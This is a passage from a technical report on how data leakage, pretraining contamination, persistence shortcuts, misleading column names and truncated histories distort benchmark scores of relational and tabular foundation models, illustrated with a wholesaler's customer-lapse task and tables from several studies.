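For the wholesaler, a model that predicts that everyone will stay has a macro-F1 of 0.44. Suppose a leaky support set causes it to flag 300 customers at random. On average it will catch 60 of the 200 who lapse and wrongly flag 240 others. This list is useless to the sales team, but macro-F1 rises to 0.49 because a model that never predicts a class gets an F1 of zero for that class.

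For this reason the SAP researchers measure the distance from the clean score in either direction. A company that looked only for falling scores would miss the cases where scores rise.

### Reversed rankings

Companies often run tests to choose between two models, and a leak can distort that choice even if it barely changes the average score. The larger study compared each of the four variants with the baseline on every task. It counted a reversal when the variant was ahead with clean data and behind with a leaky support set, or the other way round. It excluded ties, which removed the seven tasks with identical clean scores.

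| Variant compared with the baseline | Hop zero | One hop | Two hops | All 20 columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP-8 | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 5 |
| PluRel | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 5 |
| TabICL | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 1 of 5 |
| Bimodal | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 3 of 5 |

That makes 32 reversals in 92 comparisons, some involving tiny differences. In predicting whether a searcher was logged in, PluRel trailed the baseline by 0.0056 with clean data and led by 0.0014 with leaked columns one hop away. The researchers therefore repeated the count, requiring a minimum gap between the two models both before and after the leak. This left 24 reversals at a minimum gap of 0.005, 20 at 0.01, and 12 at 0.02.

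The 12 reversals that survive all come from hop zero or the condition with all 20 columns, so the evidence that distant leaks reverse rankings is weak. Eleven come from two clinical trial tasks and are not independent of each other. On study-outcome, for example, the baseline led all four variants with clean data and fell behind all four after the leak at hop zero. The baseline's drop of 0.144 contributed to all four reversals.

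Chance may also explain some of the reversals. The researchers ran each comparison with one fixed sample of the data, so they could not measure how much the scores would vary with a different support set. The user-repeat task, which accounts for nine of the 32 reversals, has only 246 test rows. The study shows convincingly that a leaky support set can change which model looks better, but the reversal rate could be much lower or higher in other databases.

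### Ranking the suspects

Both studies test whether software can find the leaked columns without knowing which they are. Their main method uses integrated gradients, a technique that estimates how much each input contributed to a model's output. It works as follows:

1. Run the encoder on the leaky support rows and train a ridge classifier, a simple linear model, to predict the labels from the encoder's output. It stands in for TabPFN because its gradients are cheap to calculate.
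2. For each column, start with an input of zero and move towards the actual value in 12 steps, keeping the same linked rows throughout.
3. At each step, measure how strongly a small change in the column would affect the classifier's margin, which is the gap between its chosen class and the next best one.
4. Average these sensitivities and multiply by the column's value. For a column with encoded value x and a margin F, the result is

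x × (1/12) × Σ ∂F/∂x, with the sum taken over the 12 steps.

5. Combine the column's average score with the average of its strongest 10% of cases, so that a column which matters only for a few rows still stands out.
6. Compare the column with others of the same type in the same table, and flag it if its score is unusually high.

The larger study compares this method with two others. The first, mutual information, measures how much a column's value reduces uncertainty about the label, without using the model. The second is the removal screen described earlier, which leaves out one column at a time and requires a separate run for each.

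The next table gives each method's AUROC for ranking leaked columns above ordinary ones.

| Method | Hop zero | One hop | Two hops | All 20 columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.76 |
| Mutual information | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Leaving out one column | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.66 |

Integrated gradients and leaving out one column work well at hop zero. The five columns that integrated gradients ranked highest included at least one leak in 88% of runs at hop zero, but in none at two hops. Mutual information scored low at hop zero, which is odd because each of the three leaked columns completely determines the label and should have ranked at the top. The implementation may handle text columns badly, so this result is weak evidence about mutual information in general.

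### Why removing the suspects did not restore the score

After ranking the columns, the researchers removed every flagged one from both the support set and the queries, and ran the pipeline again. The result often moved closer to the clean score, but not reliably. The user-ignore task in the smaller study shows why:

| Support set | Macro-F1 before removal | Columns removed | Macro-F1 after removal |
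|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.722 | 17 ordinary | 0.622 |
| Three leaked columns at hop zero | 0.470 | 3 leaked, 16 ordinary | 0.612 |
| All 20 leaked columns | 0.470 | 9 leaked, 14 ordinary | 0.470 |

With three leaked columns, the detector found all of them and the score recovered by more than half. The remaining gap is almost the same as the loss from running the detector on clean data, so it probably comes from the detector removing useful columns along with the leaked ones. With all 20 leaked columns, the detector missed 11 and the score did not recover.

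Missing a single leaked column can be enough to keep the score down. On study-outcome, the detector removed two of the three leaked columns and no ordinary ones, but the score stayed at 0.434, against 0.500 with clean data. The detector missed the numerical copy of the label, which ranked sixth and fell short of the threshold.

The larger study mostly flags columns that score in the top 10% of a run, so it flags some even when nothing has leaked. At hop zero, about 36% of the flagged columns were leaks, and the method found 72% of all leaks. A stricter threshold removes fewer useful columns but misses more leaks, so changing the threshold would not solve the problem. The ranking is therefore more useful as a short list for review by someone who knows when staff fill in each column than as a list of columns to delete.

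Listing the columns that the support set has and the queries lack is a much simpler check, and in these experiments it would have found every leaked column. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) argues that companies should treat training data and live data as production assets, on a par with the algorithm. For an in-context model, the support set serves as the training data. Before each run, the wholesaler can compare the support set's columns with those of the live queries. It can also compare their fill rates, which would expose the closure reason. Better still, it can build the support rows with a point-in-time join, so that past and present customers have the same kind of record.

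Attribution is more useful when no live queries exist yet, for example when a consultant receives only an old copy of the database. Every row in that copy may contain the leak, in which case comparing columns would find nothing.

### Leaks in real sales orders

The larger study also includes a test with real columns instead of artificial ones, using SAP sales orders from RelBench. *SALT* (Klein, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) first published these orders, which come from a single company and cover 2018 to 2020. Eight fields, such as the sales office and the payment terms, are prediction targets because users fill them in late in entering an order. A finished order in the support set may therefore contain all eight, while an order that a clerk is still entering may contain none.

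The SAP researchers ran the baseline pipeline on four of the eight tasks, with and without the other seven target fields. Average macro-F1 was 0.362 without these fields and 0.293 with them. After the detector removed the columns it flagged, the average was 0.294.

| Field to predict | Change with the other target fields | Change after detector-based removal |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery terms of an order | −0.235 | −0.252 |
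| Plant that supplies an item | −0.033 | −0.010 |
| Delivery terms of an item | −0.008 | −0.008 |
| Sales office | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Both changes are relative to the score without the other target fields. About 85% of the total drop comes from one task, the delivery terms of an order, and removal made the score on that task slightly worse. The sales office score could hardly have changed, since always guessing the most common office is already right 99.88% of the time. The average barely changed after removal, although the plant task improved.

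It is unclear from the description of the experiment whether the queries also had the additional fields. If they did, the drop would be surprising, because the delivery terms of an order's items should help to predict those of the order itself. The drop is easier to explain if only the finished orders had the additional fields, as in the artificial tests.

It is also uncertain whether all seven fields are leaks. Klein and colleagues describe the eight fields as late entries but do not give their order within the form, so some may be legitimate inputs for predicting others. The SAP researchers therefore call the fields candidates for leakage.

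## Test data in the pretraining corpus

The leaks described so far come from data that the user supplies. A pretrained model can also already contain the answers, because its training corpus may include the test database or other records of the same events.

### What a time split cannot remove

For example, one task in RelBench's Formula 1 database is to predict whether a driver will fail to finish a race. The benchmark hides every result after the cut-off date, and a correct date filter keeps those results out of the model's input. But news reports, encyclopaedias and downloadable tables also contain race results, so a language model trained on web text may have memorised who retired from which race. If its input includes a driver's name and a date, it can answer partly from memory, which it could not do for next season's races.

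The corpus may contain the test database itself, a copy of its public source with different table and column names, or only text about the same events. A time split of the test task's rows prevents none of this, because the developers may have collected the corpus years after the test period. In Kaufman and colleagues' terms, the corpus is part of the training set, all of which must be legitimate for every test case.

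Testing on a private database reduces the risk of leakage but does not remove it. Suppose the wholesaler tests a model on task rows dated 1 March 2020. No public corpus contains its orders, but a model trained on data up to 2025 could have learned from other companies' records that restaurants stopped buying later that March.

None of the audits below measured how test data in the pretraining corpus affects scores on the Formula 1 tasks. Such data could have raised the score of Gemma3-27B, the language model that Ranjan and colleagues compared with their Relational Transformer. If it did, the Relational Transformer's real advantage was larger than published.

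### Searching the corpus

If developers publish their corpus, others can search it for test data. Gorla and Puduppully (2026), in *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, did this for Tabula-8B, a language model further trained on T4, a collection of about four million tables. Out of 165 datasets, they checked the ten on which the model was most accurate and found contamination in eight.

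T4 contained records from the test data for seven of the eight datasets. In one, the task is to predict whether each of 753 women is in the labour force. All 753 rows were in T4 with their labels, although some column names differed slightly, and the model's accuracy was 99.6%. In another, the task is to predict the closing price of Bitcoin, and some of the test days appeared in T4 up to four times.

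The eighth dataset records workouts on Peloton exercise equipment, and the task is to name the day of the week from the date and other details. The search found no Peloton records, but it found 844 records in unrelated tables that contained both "2021-11-30" and "Tuesday", so the model could have memorised the pairing. This is a weak example of leakage, because anyone can work out the weekday from the date at prediction time. But it shows that a corpus can contain an answer without containing any test rows. The Formula 1 database could have the same problem, since a search for matching rows would miss a race report that names the retired drivers.

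This kind of search can prove that test data is present but not that it is absent, because T4 contains millions of files and Gorla and Puduppully looked only for patterns they had thought of. They also searched only for the datasets with the highest scores, so eight in ten is not an estimate for the whole benchmark.

To see whether the overlap mattered, they trained a comparison model from the same base model, Llama 3, on general instructions and 10,000 examples of the answer format, but without T4. Both models then predicted which quarter of its range a number would fall in. The table shows how many percentage points each scored above a rule that always picks the most common answer.

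| Tasks | Datasets | Tabula-8B | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices and other financial series | 12 | 66.1 | 48.2 |
| All others | 14 | 6.5 | 6.7 |

Tabula-8B was better only on the financial series, which are widely copied online and include the datasets with confirmed overlap. Memorisation is the most likely reason, but the financial tables also contain a target proxy, the adjusted closing price, which is usually almost equal to the closing price. A model trained more on reading numbers from tables would make better use of this proxy.

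### Questioning the model

Most developers do not publish their corpus, so outsiders have to test the model. The simplest test is to give a language model part of a table and prompt it to continue. If it reproduces the next rows exactly, it has almost certainly seen them. A model that fails this test can still have useful knowledge of the table.

Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, use multiple-choice questions to test whether a dataset is contaminated. Some questions hide about a fifth of the columns in a real row, and the model has to pick the correct values from five options. In others, it has to pick the one real row from five complete rows. They choose rows with unusual combinations of values, which are harder to guess. If a model gets significantly more answers right than random guessing would, they classify the dataset as contaminated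 for that model.

Researchers found contamination in four of eight well-known public datasets, and none in a synthetic table they made as a control. All six models in their published register showed contamination on one of the four, a census table on income. In the recitation test on that table, none of the models they tested reproduced a single row in 250 attempts. Larger models generally showed stronger signs of contamination.

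However, a model can beat random guessing without having seen the dataset. In the Titanic passenger list, for example, it could predict that someone called "Mrs" is a woman. Silvestri and colleagues test for this using altered versions of each dataset. One version shuffles each column separately, which keeps the typical values but breaks up the real rows. Another replaces names and categories with codes. On the Titanic data, accuracy stayed fairly high after shuffling but fell sharply with codes. The models' success therefore came partly from information about which values are typical, and it depended on recognisable names.

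The same method would suit the Formula 1 database. A question could name a driver and a race and offer five finishing positions. A model that did much better than a guess based on the driver's usual finishing positions would probably have memorized the race results.

Multiple-choice questions cannot prove that a model was never trained on a dataset, and Silvestri and colleagues did not measure how far contamination raises a score. The questions also require a model that answers in text, so they do not work directly on TabPFN or the Relational Transformer.

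### Evidence from time-series models

The clearest measurements of overlap between pretraining and test data come from time-series foundation models, which forecast sequences such as daily sales. In *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) traced how 22 such models used 401 datasets in training and testing. Only 6% of the datasets had never been used to pretrain or fine-tune any of the models. Dataset names are a poor guide to overlap because one set of electricity records appears in different collections as "ElectricityLoadDiagrams20112014", "Electricity" and "ECL".

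One earlier benchmark unintentionally included three datasets on which some of its models had been pretrained. According to Meyer and colleagues, these models' squared error on those datasets was 47% to 184% lower than that of the best models without the leak, whereas the best foundation model's advantage on clean datasets was 0.3% to 14%. An error cannot fall by more than 100%, so the first range probably describes how much higher the other models' error was, which would make the error of the models with the leak 32% to 65% lower. The leaked and clean datasets also differ in other ways, so the leak may not explain the whole gap.

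The GIFT-Eval benchmark paper gives a more direct comparison between two versions of a model called Moirai, one trained for the paper on a corpus with no test data and an earlier one whose corpus overlapped slightly with the tests. In the published results, six pairs of figures for one traffic dataset reappear under another, apparently because of a copying error, so the last column below leaves out the second dataset.

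| Model size | Reduction in percentage error with the leak, in points | Same, without the doubtful dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 4 | 4 |
| Base | 13 | 15 |
| Large | 34 | 22 |

The largest model gained most either way. The two corpora probably differed in more than the leaked data, so these figures are also approximate.

A model can benefit from training data that covers the test period, even if that data doesn't include the test series. Meyer and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model forecast metro ridership in Madrid without being trained on any metro data. Its average error was 439 when its training data on buses, roads and trains stopped at the start of the test period, and 248 when those series continued through it.

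Meyer and colleagues then tried a less favourable case, training a small model on 484 series, including seven stock indices, and testing it on the American S&P 500 index during the crash of early 2020. The average error up to 1 May was 190 when the data for the seven indices ran through 2020, and 217 when it ended in 2019. The model with the leaked data did better in eight of ten runs, and after 1 May the two versions were equal on average. The gain is modest and comes from one event, but only about 1,600 of more than 205,000 training observations were leaked. This supports the concern about the wholesaler's test on 2020 data, although nobody has run the equivalent experiment with a relational model.

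### The case that models gain little

Some developers have searched their own corpora and concluded that overlap hardly matters. Polewczyk, Schambach and colleagues (2026), in *FlexTab*, present an in-context model from SAP that they pretrained on about 300,000 real tables. They searched these for the 158 tables on which they tested the model, in two ways:

1. They computed a fingerprint for every row that does not depend on the order of columns. If at least 10% of a test table's rows matched rows in one training table, they counted the test table as leaked. This found 8 tables, but the method misses a copy if someone has dropped a column or written 5 as 5.0.
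2. They used a neural network to estimate how much any two tables overlap, had an AI agent review the three closest matches for each test table, and checked the agent's positive findings by hand. This raised the total to 25 tables. For two of them, the matching tables lacked the column to be predicted.

To measure the effect, they compared FlexTab with TabPFN-2.6, whose synthetic training data could not have included the test tables. For each test table, they subtracted TabPFN's score from FlexTab's. If FlexTab had memorised test data, this difference should be larger on the contaminated tables than on the clean ones. They limited the comparison to two mostly numerical benchmarks, which contain 87 of the test tables and 21 of the 25 matches. FlexTab is strongest on tables with a lot of text, few of which were contaminated, so including those tables would have biased the result.

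The median difference was −0.2% on clean tables and −0.3% on contaminated ones, so FlexTab gained nothing on a typical contaminated table. Two statistical tests showed no significant difference between the groups, but a third, which is more sensitive to extreme values, did. A median would not show a large gain on two or three tables. The comparison is therefore good evidence against a general advantage from contamination, but FlexTab may still have memorised a few tables.

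Polewczyk and colleagues also expect little memorisation because training uses each table only a few times, with a random selection of rows and a randomly chosen column to predict. A time-series model, by contrast, is always trained to continue the series, which is also the test task. This may explain why Moirai gained so much and FlexTab so little. The search did not cover RelBench, another benchmark with reported FlexTab scores.

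*Enhancing Tabular Learners with Context-Aware Semantic Embeddings* (Schindler, Schambach and Höhne, 2026) makes a similar argument for CASE, a system that uses a language model to turn rows into extra columns for a tabular model. The SAP researchers trained Google's Gemma 3 further on T4, the corpus in which Gorla and Puduppully found so much test data. An earlier study had found no overlap between T4 and CARTE, one of the three main benchmarks used to evaluate CASE. That finding doesn't cover the other two benchmarks or Gemma's original training data, which is not public.

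Schindler and colleagues offer three further pieces of evidence:

- Accuracy rises as the language model receives more example rows, whereas a model with memorised labels should do well without any. But the extra columns already gave a substantial gain with no examples at all, and examples may also help a model to recognise a table it has seen.
- When they replaced the letters in all column names and text values according to a fixed code, accuracy on CARTE fell from 80.8% to 78.2%, about the same as without CASE (78.3%). This shows that the gain depends on readable text. It does not show whether the model used general knowledge or remembered rows, since the code would disrupt both.
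- CASE also did well on STRABLE, a benchmark from 2026, where it raised accuracy from 65.1% to 76.3%. This is stronger evidence if the tables themselves are new, and weaker if the benchmark collects tables that were already online.

Memorisation is thus not the only explanation for the gains from CASE, but none of these checks rules it out. A test on tables created after both corpora would be more convincing.

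### Synthetic data, held-out databases and published lists

The most reliable defence is to pretrain on synthetic data, because a generated table cannot contain test rows. This need not reduce accuracy. *No Need to Train Your RDB Foundation Model* presents RDBLearn, which summarises linked tables with fixed SQL queries and passes the result to a tabular model pretrained on synthetic single tables. RDBLearn's average AUROC on eight RelBench tasks was 74.8, against 72.7 for KumoRFM.

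Adding a language model to the pipeline removes this protection. RDBLearn can let an AI agent propose summary columns, but the paper warns that this increases the risk of leakage because the benchmarks may have been in the language model's pretraining data. The same risk applies to the coding agent that Xu, Hu and colleagues used to write features, because the log they checked does not record what the underlying model learned in pretraining.

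Developers who pretrain on real databases can hold out a whole database for testing. Holding out a single task is not enough, because all tasks on a database share its rows. Not all published scores come from this stricter test. *No Need to Train Your RDB Foundation Model* notes that three competitors in its comparison, including the Relational Transformer, had been pretrained on the benchmark's databases. It gives the Relational Transformer an average AUROC of 69.7 on the eight tasks. The scores that Polewczyk and colleagues list for the same model and tasks average 65.8. The additional pretraining probably explains most of the gap, though different software versions may also contribute.

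Pretraining on the target database is sometimes acceptable. The wholesaler could pretrain on its own records from before the prediction time, but the resulting score would not show how the model performs on an unseen database. Holding out a database also does not remove copies of its source, or other records of the same events, from the corpus.

Publishing the list of training data lets others look for overlap with test data. Gorla and Puduppully chose Tabula-8B for their audit because its developers had released the corpus, the model and the tests. Such openness puts developers at a disadvantage, since a private corpus may contain just as much test data without anyone finding it. FlexTab's developers have published their overlap counts and the model but keep the corpus private.

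### When the vendor discloses little

KumoRFM's developers have not published its training data. NVIDIA's documentation for KumoRFM states that the model was not trained on RelBench datasets, and then demonstrates it on the Formula 1 database. Outsiders cannot verify that statement, and it would still be true if the corpus contained the same race results from another source.

*No Need to Train Your RDB Foundation Model* includes KumoRFM's scores only for reference, objecting that KumoRFM had access to unknown real-world datasets. The paper promotes a competing system, but its objection is sound. The objection is about missing information, and the paper presents no evidence that KumoRFM memorised anything.

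A buyer such as the wholesaler can ask the vendor whether the pretraining corpus included other copies of the benchmarks' public sources, and what the date of its latest record is. The buyer can also ask whether any part of the system, such as the component that reads text, comes from a language model with its own corpus.

The date the corpus ends matters most, because it allows a test without trusting the vendor's other answers. Meyer and colleagues recommend testing only on data from after the latest training date of any model in the comparison. If the vendor's corpus ends in September 2025, the wholesaler can use its task rows dated 1 December 2025 and 1 March 2026. If the vendor gives no date, the model's release date is a safe substitute, provided the vendor has not updated the model since. The wholesaler would have only two prediction times, and an unusual winter could affect both,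 so it should add new ones as their outcome windows close.

The wholesaler can also run a model pretrained on synthetic data on the same rows. Suppose the vendor's model beats that model by five AUROC points on RelBench but does no better on the wholesaler's recent rows. The vendor's model may have memorised test data, or it may suit online shoppers better than restaurants. Either way, the public score is a poor guide for this buyer.

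## Shortcuts that are available at prediction time

A model can pass every check described so far and still rely on a pattern that the deployer did not want. Suppose the wholesaler keeps a full history of every field, uses only labels whose outcome windows have closed, and uses a model that was not pretrained on its data. Most of the model's score may still come from predicting that customers who ordered nothing over the winter will order nothing in the spring. This is not leakage, because the wholesaler knows on 1 March who ordered over the winter. But the sales team knows it too, and wanted warnings about customers who are still ordering but may stop.

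Forecasters call this tendency of an outcome to repeat itself persistence. It is the shortcut with the most evidence in relational models.

### How much past labels contribute

Developers deliberately give these models past labels. Kumo AI's *KumoRFM-2* describes using the entity's history as "lagged targets", which are earlier values of the outcome. Ranjan and colleagues removed or scrambled one part of the Relational Transformer's input at a time and found that the model relies heavily on past labels. They tested the pretrained model both without further training (zero-shot) and after further training on the task (fine-tuning).

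| Change to the input | AUROC, zero-shot | AUROC, fine-tuned | R-squared (%), zero-shot | R-squared (%), fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1 | 77.2 | 22.8 | 33.2 |
| Own past labels removed | 53.8 | 77.1 | −5.5 | 26.7 |
| Labels of other entities removed | 70.6 | 77.4 | 22.9 | 31.0 |
| Column and table names shuffled | 69.5 | 77.5 | 20.5 | 33.2 |

Without the entity's own past labels, the zero-shot model ranks cases little better than chance, and its numerical forecasts are worse than always predicting the mean. Removing other entities' labels makes no difference. The model therefore mostly extrapolates from each entity's own past labels and learns little about the task from other entities' examples. Its successor, RT-J, may behave differently. According to the Stanford Tabular and Relational Project, RT-J keeps the architecture but ranks candidate examples by how often random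 walks through the database reach them.

Removing the wholesaler's past labels barely changes the fine-tuned model's AUROC, but the model may still rely on persistence. The past labels only summarize the orders table, so a fine-tuned model can work out from the order dates that a customer bought nothing last winter. The ablation cannot distinguish a model that still relies on persistence from one that has found better signals.

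A simpler check is to compare the model with the plain mean of each entity's past labels. Over ten yes-or-no tasks, this mean reached an average AUROC of 66.7, against 69.7 for the zero-shot Relational Transformer and 64.6 for the language model Gemma3-27B. The Relational Transformer's published result, 90.3% of the AUROC of fully trained models, looks less impressive given that the mean reaches about 86% and random guessing reaches 65%.

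Ranjan and colleagues call their model the only one that consistently beats the mean. Their own results show it behind on four of the ten tasks, including all three about losing customers or products:

| Task | Mean of past labels | Relational Transformer, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, products that get no more reviews | 73.0 | 70.9 |
| Amazon, lost customers | 64.4 | 64.0 |
| H&M, lost customers | 64.4 | 62.8 |
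| Stack Exchange, active users | 83.5 | 75.7 |
| Stack Exchange, users who earn a badge | 66.2 | 80.1 |
| Formula 1, drivers who fail to finish | 75.4 | 81.2 |

After more pretraining on the target database, the model fell short of the mean only on the H&M task.

Models trained separately for each task don't always beat a rule that predicts the best constant for each entity from its training history. When Hayler and colleagues re-ran published methods, this rule beat RelGNN, a graph network, and RelGT, a transformer, on four of 21 tasks each. Only TabPFN-Rel, which the same team develops, and a fine-tuned Relational Transformer pretrained on artificial databases beat the rule on every task.

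### When persistence is enough

Persistence is informative, and some decisions need nothing more. If the wholesaler wants to leave 200 customers off the mailing list for a printed catalogue, those who have not ordered for a long time are a sensible choice, whatever the reason. The rule is easy to explain and takes little compute. In Hayler and colleagues' experiments, the constant took 0.2 seconds per task on average, while RelGT took more than eight hours, excluding data preparation.

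Unlike a leaked score, a high score from persistence will carry over from the test to actual use if customers keep behaving as they did. But the wholesaler would be wrong to read it as evidence that the model can do something other than predict that past behaviour will continue.

New customers are the clearest case, because they have no past labels. *OpenRFM* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) measures how often the Relational Transformer can find any label. For each task, it calculates the share of predictions for which the model's search along the keys reaches another row of the task table.

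| Task | Share that reach a labelled row | Relational Transformer, AUROC | LightGBM without linked tables, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will a driver qualify in the top three? | 89.3% | 0.824 | 0.739 |
| Will a clinical trial succeed? | 0.2% | 0.493 | 0.701 |

Every trial is new, so the model has almost no history to extend and performs no better than chance. LightGBM finds plenty of signal in the columns of the trial's own row, but this version of the model does not use it. Labels from related trials can partly make up for this, as the earlier tests with neighbours' labels showed.

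The loss is smaller for a model that can use other information. *Foundation Models for Sparse Multirelational Risk Prediction in Global Supply Chains* reports an AUROC of about 0.80 for predicting which suppliers will break compliance rules. For suppliers with no history, the AUROC is 0.729, using only descriptive data about them. The AUROC alone makes the model look more useful for this group than it is, because a list that catches 90% of the risky suppliers would be 62% risky, compared with 54% if the company flagged every supplier.

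Persistence also fails when behaviour changes. On the Formula 1 top-three task, the mean of past labels scored 85.0 in tests by Ranjan and colleagues, but the constant used by Hayler and colleagues scored only 55.7. This is probably mainly because the constant uses only the training history, while the mean includes results up to each race. The test races span several years, and a driver's record from before then predicts later seasons poorly.

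A past label does not show why a customer left. Late deliveries may have caused both the earlier lapse and the next one. A model that already has the past label gains little from the delivery dates, so it may give them almost no weight. The sales team would receive an accurate list of customers likely to leave without learning that late deliveries are the problem.

### Scoring the groups separately

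The wholesaler can group the test customers by their last known label to see how much of its score comes from persistence. Suppose it has 1,000 customers on 1 March. A simple rule gives each customer the label from the 1 December row, whose window has just closed. Customers who joined after 1 December have no label, so they get the average rate.

| Customers | Number | No order by 29 May | AUROC of the rule |
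|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered last winter | 740 | 50 | 0.50 |
| Did not order last winter | 160 | 120 | 0.50 |
| Joined since 1 December | 100 | 30 | 0.50 |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 0.83 |

The rule has an overall AUROC of 0.83 but cannot rank customers within any group, because everyone in a group has the same value. It therefore cannot pick out the customers the sales team most wants to find, the 50 who ordered last winter and are about to stop. A model with the same overall AUROC could have the same problem or could rank well within each group, and the two cases can be told apart only by scoring each group separately.

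Small groups make these scores uncertain. With 50 lapsing customers among 740, an AUROC of 0.70 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.62 to 0.78. The wholesaler can narrow this interval by combining several prediction times, though seeing the same customers again adds less information than seeing new ones.

If the sales team only contacts customers who are still ordering, it's simpler to change the task. The wholesaler can drop everyone who did not order in the previous 90 days from the task table, for both training and testing. The model then gets no credit for naming customers already known to be gone. It can still use longer histories, such as a customer's habit of pausing every summer, and the sales team may want it to.

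### Shortcuts from too few training tasks

A relational database may have millions of rows but only a few prediction tasks. A model trained on one task can discard any information that does not help with it. If the wholesaler trains a model only to predict lapses, the model might represent each customer by little more than the days since their last order. That would work for predicting lapses but would be a poor starting point for predicting late payment.

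*Task Scarcity and Label Leakage in Relational Transfer Learning* (Azevedo, Loures and Correa, 2026) uses "label leakage" to mean that a model's internal representation of an entity absorbs whatever predicts the training label and then transfers badly to other tasks. This report calls that a shortcut, because the model uses no information from after the prediction time and its score on the original task is sound. Filtering by date or removing a column would not help.

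Their test system, K-Space, uses fixed parts of the tabular model TabICL to read each row and to make the final prediction. Only the graph network between them learns, so any shortcut must arise there. To suppress shortcuts, they change how it learns:

1. Add a second small network that tries to predict the label from the query's internal vector alone.
2. For each query, calculate two gradients, which show how a small change in the vector would affect each network's error. Call the gradient of the main prediction g and that of the second network a.
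3. Remove the part of g that lies along a:

g′ = g − (g·a / a·a) a

4. Update the graph network with g′ instead of g.

Training is then less likely to make the graph network store the answer in a form that a simple predictor can use. The table gives the average AUROC on RelBench's yes-or-no tasks.

| Training tasks | Ordinary training | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| The test task itself | 0.737 | 0.722 |
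| Another task on the same database | 0.486 | 0.631 |
| Tasks on other databases only | 0.611 | 0.544 |
| All tasks together | 0.648 | 0.650 |

The paper's main result is a gain of 0.145 on a second task from the same database. The correction made transfer to a new database worse, and vendors of foundation models care about that setting. Azevedo and colleagues suggest that the correction may remove information useful across databases.

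Two details weaken the paper's interpretation of its main result, an average score of 0.486, as a collapse to chance. On the Formula 1 top-three task, the ordinary model scored 0.219, far below chance, and reversing its ranking would give 0.781. The only other Formula 1 task is about drivers who fail to finish, so the model may have recognised the strong drivers and ranked them the wrong way round. That would be a failure to transfer, but not a loss of information.

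The gain is also probably too high for two of the ten tasks, because the model's settings were chosen using the corrected version's scores on those tasks in this same-database setting. The final tuning scores, 0.702 and 0.635, reappear unchanged in the results. The settings may favour the correction on the other eight tasks too. The general concern still seems right, and training on more tasks would address it more directly. The Relational Transformer does this by hiding cells in ordinary columns and predicting them, which turns many columns into training tasks.

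### Column names

Pretrained models also use the names of columns. The Relational Transformer turns a phrase describing a column, such as "price of product", into a vector and adds it to the representation of every cell in that column. This helps it interpret a new database, but the name may be wrong. For example, the wholesaler's staff might have used a field called "fax number" for years to store the date of the next sales visit. A model that relies on the name may ignore one of the most useful columns in the database.

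On average, the model relies only slightly on column and table names. In the ablation above, shuffling all of them lowered the zero-shot AUROC by 0.6 points and R-squared by 2.3 points, and did no harm after fine-tuning. Any two of the databases share at most 4.3% of their column names, so the model must be using what the words mean rather than matching identical names. Systems that add a language model can depend on names much more, as the test with coded text in CASE suggested.

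Average benchmark results may not hold for a company whose field names are unusually misleading. To check, a company can give its columns neutral names such as "field 17", run the model again, and look at the customers whose predictions change most. If accuracy improves, some of the original names were misleading the model.

The Relational Transformer does not read the names of key columns, and it cannot distinguish two keys that point to the same table. If each order has one key for the customer who pays and another for the customer who receives the goods, the model may treat a hotel group's head office, which pays for everything, as the place that uses the supplies.

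### Histories too long for the model

Relational models limit how many linked rows they read for one prediction. A café's 12 orders fit within the limit, but a hotel chain's 20,000 do not, and the software drops the excess without warning. The model then bases its prediction on whatever pattern it finds in the remaining rows.

*Context Window Failures in Relational Foundation Models* (Correa and Azevedo, 2026) uses an artificial database called Animus, which has 100,000 bank customers. The task is to predict each customer's income in the next month, and income is the exact sum of the customer's credits. About 60% of customers receive one credit a month, while 5% receive between 1,000 and 10,000. If a customer earns 2,000 dollars through 5,000 credits and the model reads 100 of them, those 100 add up to only about 40 dollars.

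They tested each model on both individual transactions and monthly sums for each transaction type, which one query can produce. The table shows the test R-squared.

| Model | Single transactions | Monthly sums |
|---|---|---|
| Relational Transformer | 0.18 | 0.65 |
| Griffin, a graph network | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| RelGT | ran out of memory | 0.23 |
| GraphSAGE, a graph network that reads many more rows | 0.69 | 0.75 |

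The single transactions and the monthly sums describe the same activity, so a model that could read every transaction would gain little from the sums. The Relational Transformer gained 0.47. GraphSAGE gained little overall, but the effect varied widely between customers. Correa and Azevedo also scored 474 test customers separately, grouped by the number of credits after the cut-off date. In the group with 1 to 5 credits, GraphSAGE did better with single transactions (0.64 against 0.53). In the group with at least 688, it scored 0.06 with single transactions and 0.51 with monthly sums.

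Animus was designed to expose this weakness, so the gap may be narrower on real data. Truncation may also not explain the whole gap. With single transactions, the Relational Transformer scored 0.58 on the validation data but only 0.18 on the test data, although the same limit applied to both. With monthly sums, its test score ranged from −0.25 to 0.65 across six settings, which suggests unstable training. The make-up of the 474 customers is also uncertain, because the paper describes the remaining 9,526 as having no further credits, which would make their future income zero.

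The wholesaler can test for the problem by adding a table of monthly totals and comparing scores for its largest customers with and without it. Each total needs a date after the end of its month, or the new table will leak. Reporting the score by customers' number of orders is worthwhile even without the new table. The few largest customers hardly affect an average over all customers, but they may account for most of the revenue.

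### Changing the labels and features on purpose

A developer can also corrupt the context, meaning the linked rows and labels that the model reads for one prediction, and see whether the predictions get worse. Chen and colleagues shuffled either the labels among the context rows or the values of the other columns, and left the row to be predicted unchanged. The table shows the AUROC on the Formula 1 top-three task for four versions of the Relational Transformer that differ only in their pretraining.

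| Pretraining data | Unchanged | Labels shuffled | Other columns shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial databases | 0.826 | 0.823 | 0.824 |
| Artificial databases with varied links between neighbours' labels | 0.875 | 0.821 | 0.825 |
| Real databases, including the test tasks | 0.863 | 0.834 | 0.832 |
| Real databases, without the test tasks | 0.834 | 0.793 | 0.789 |

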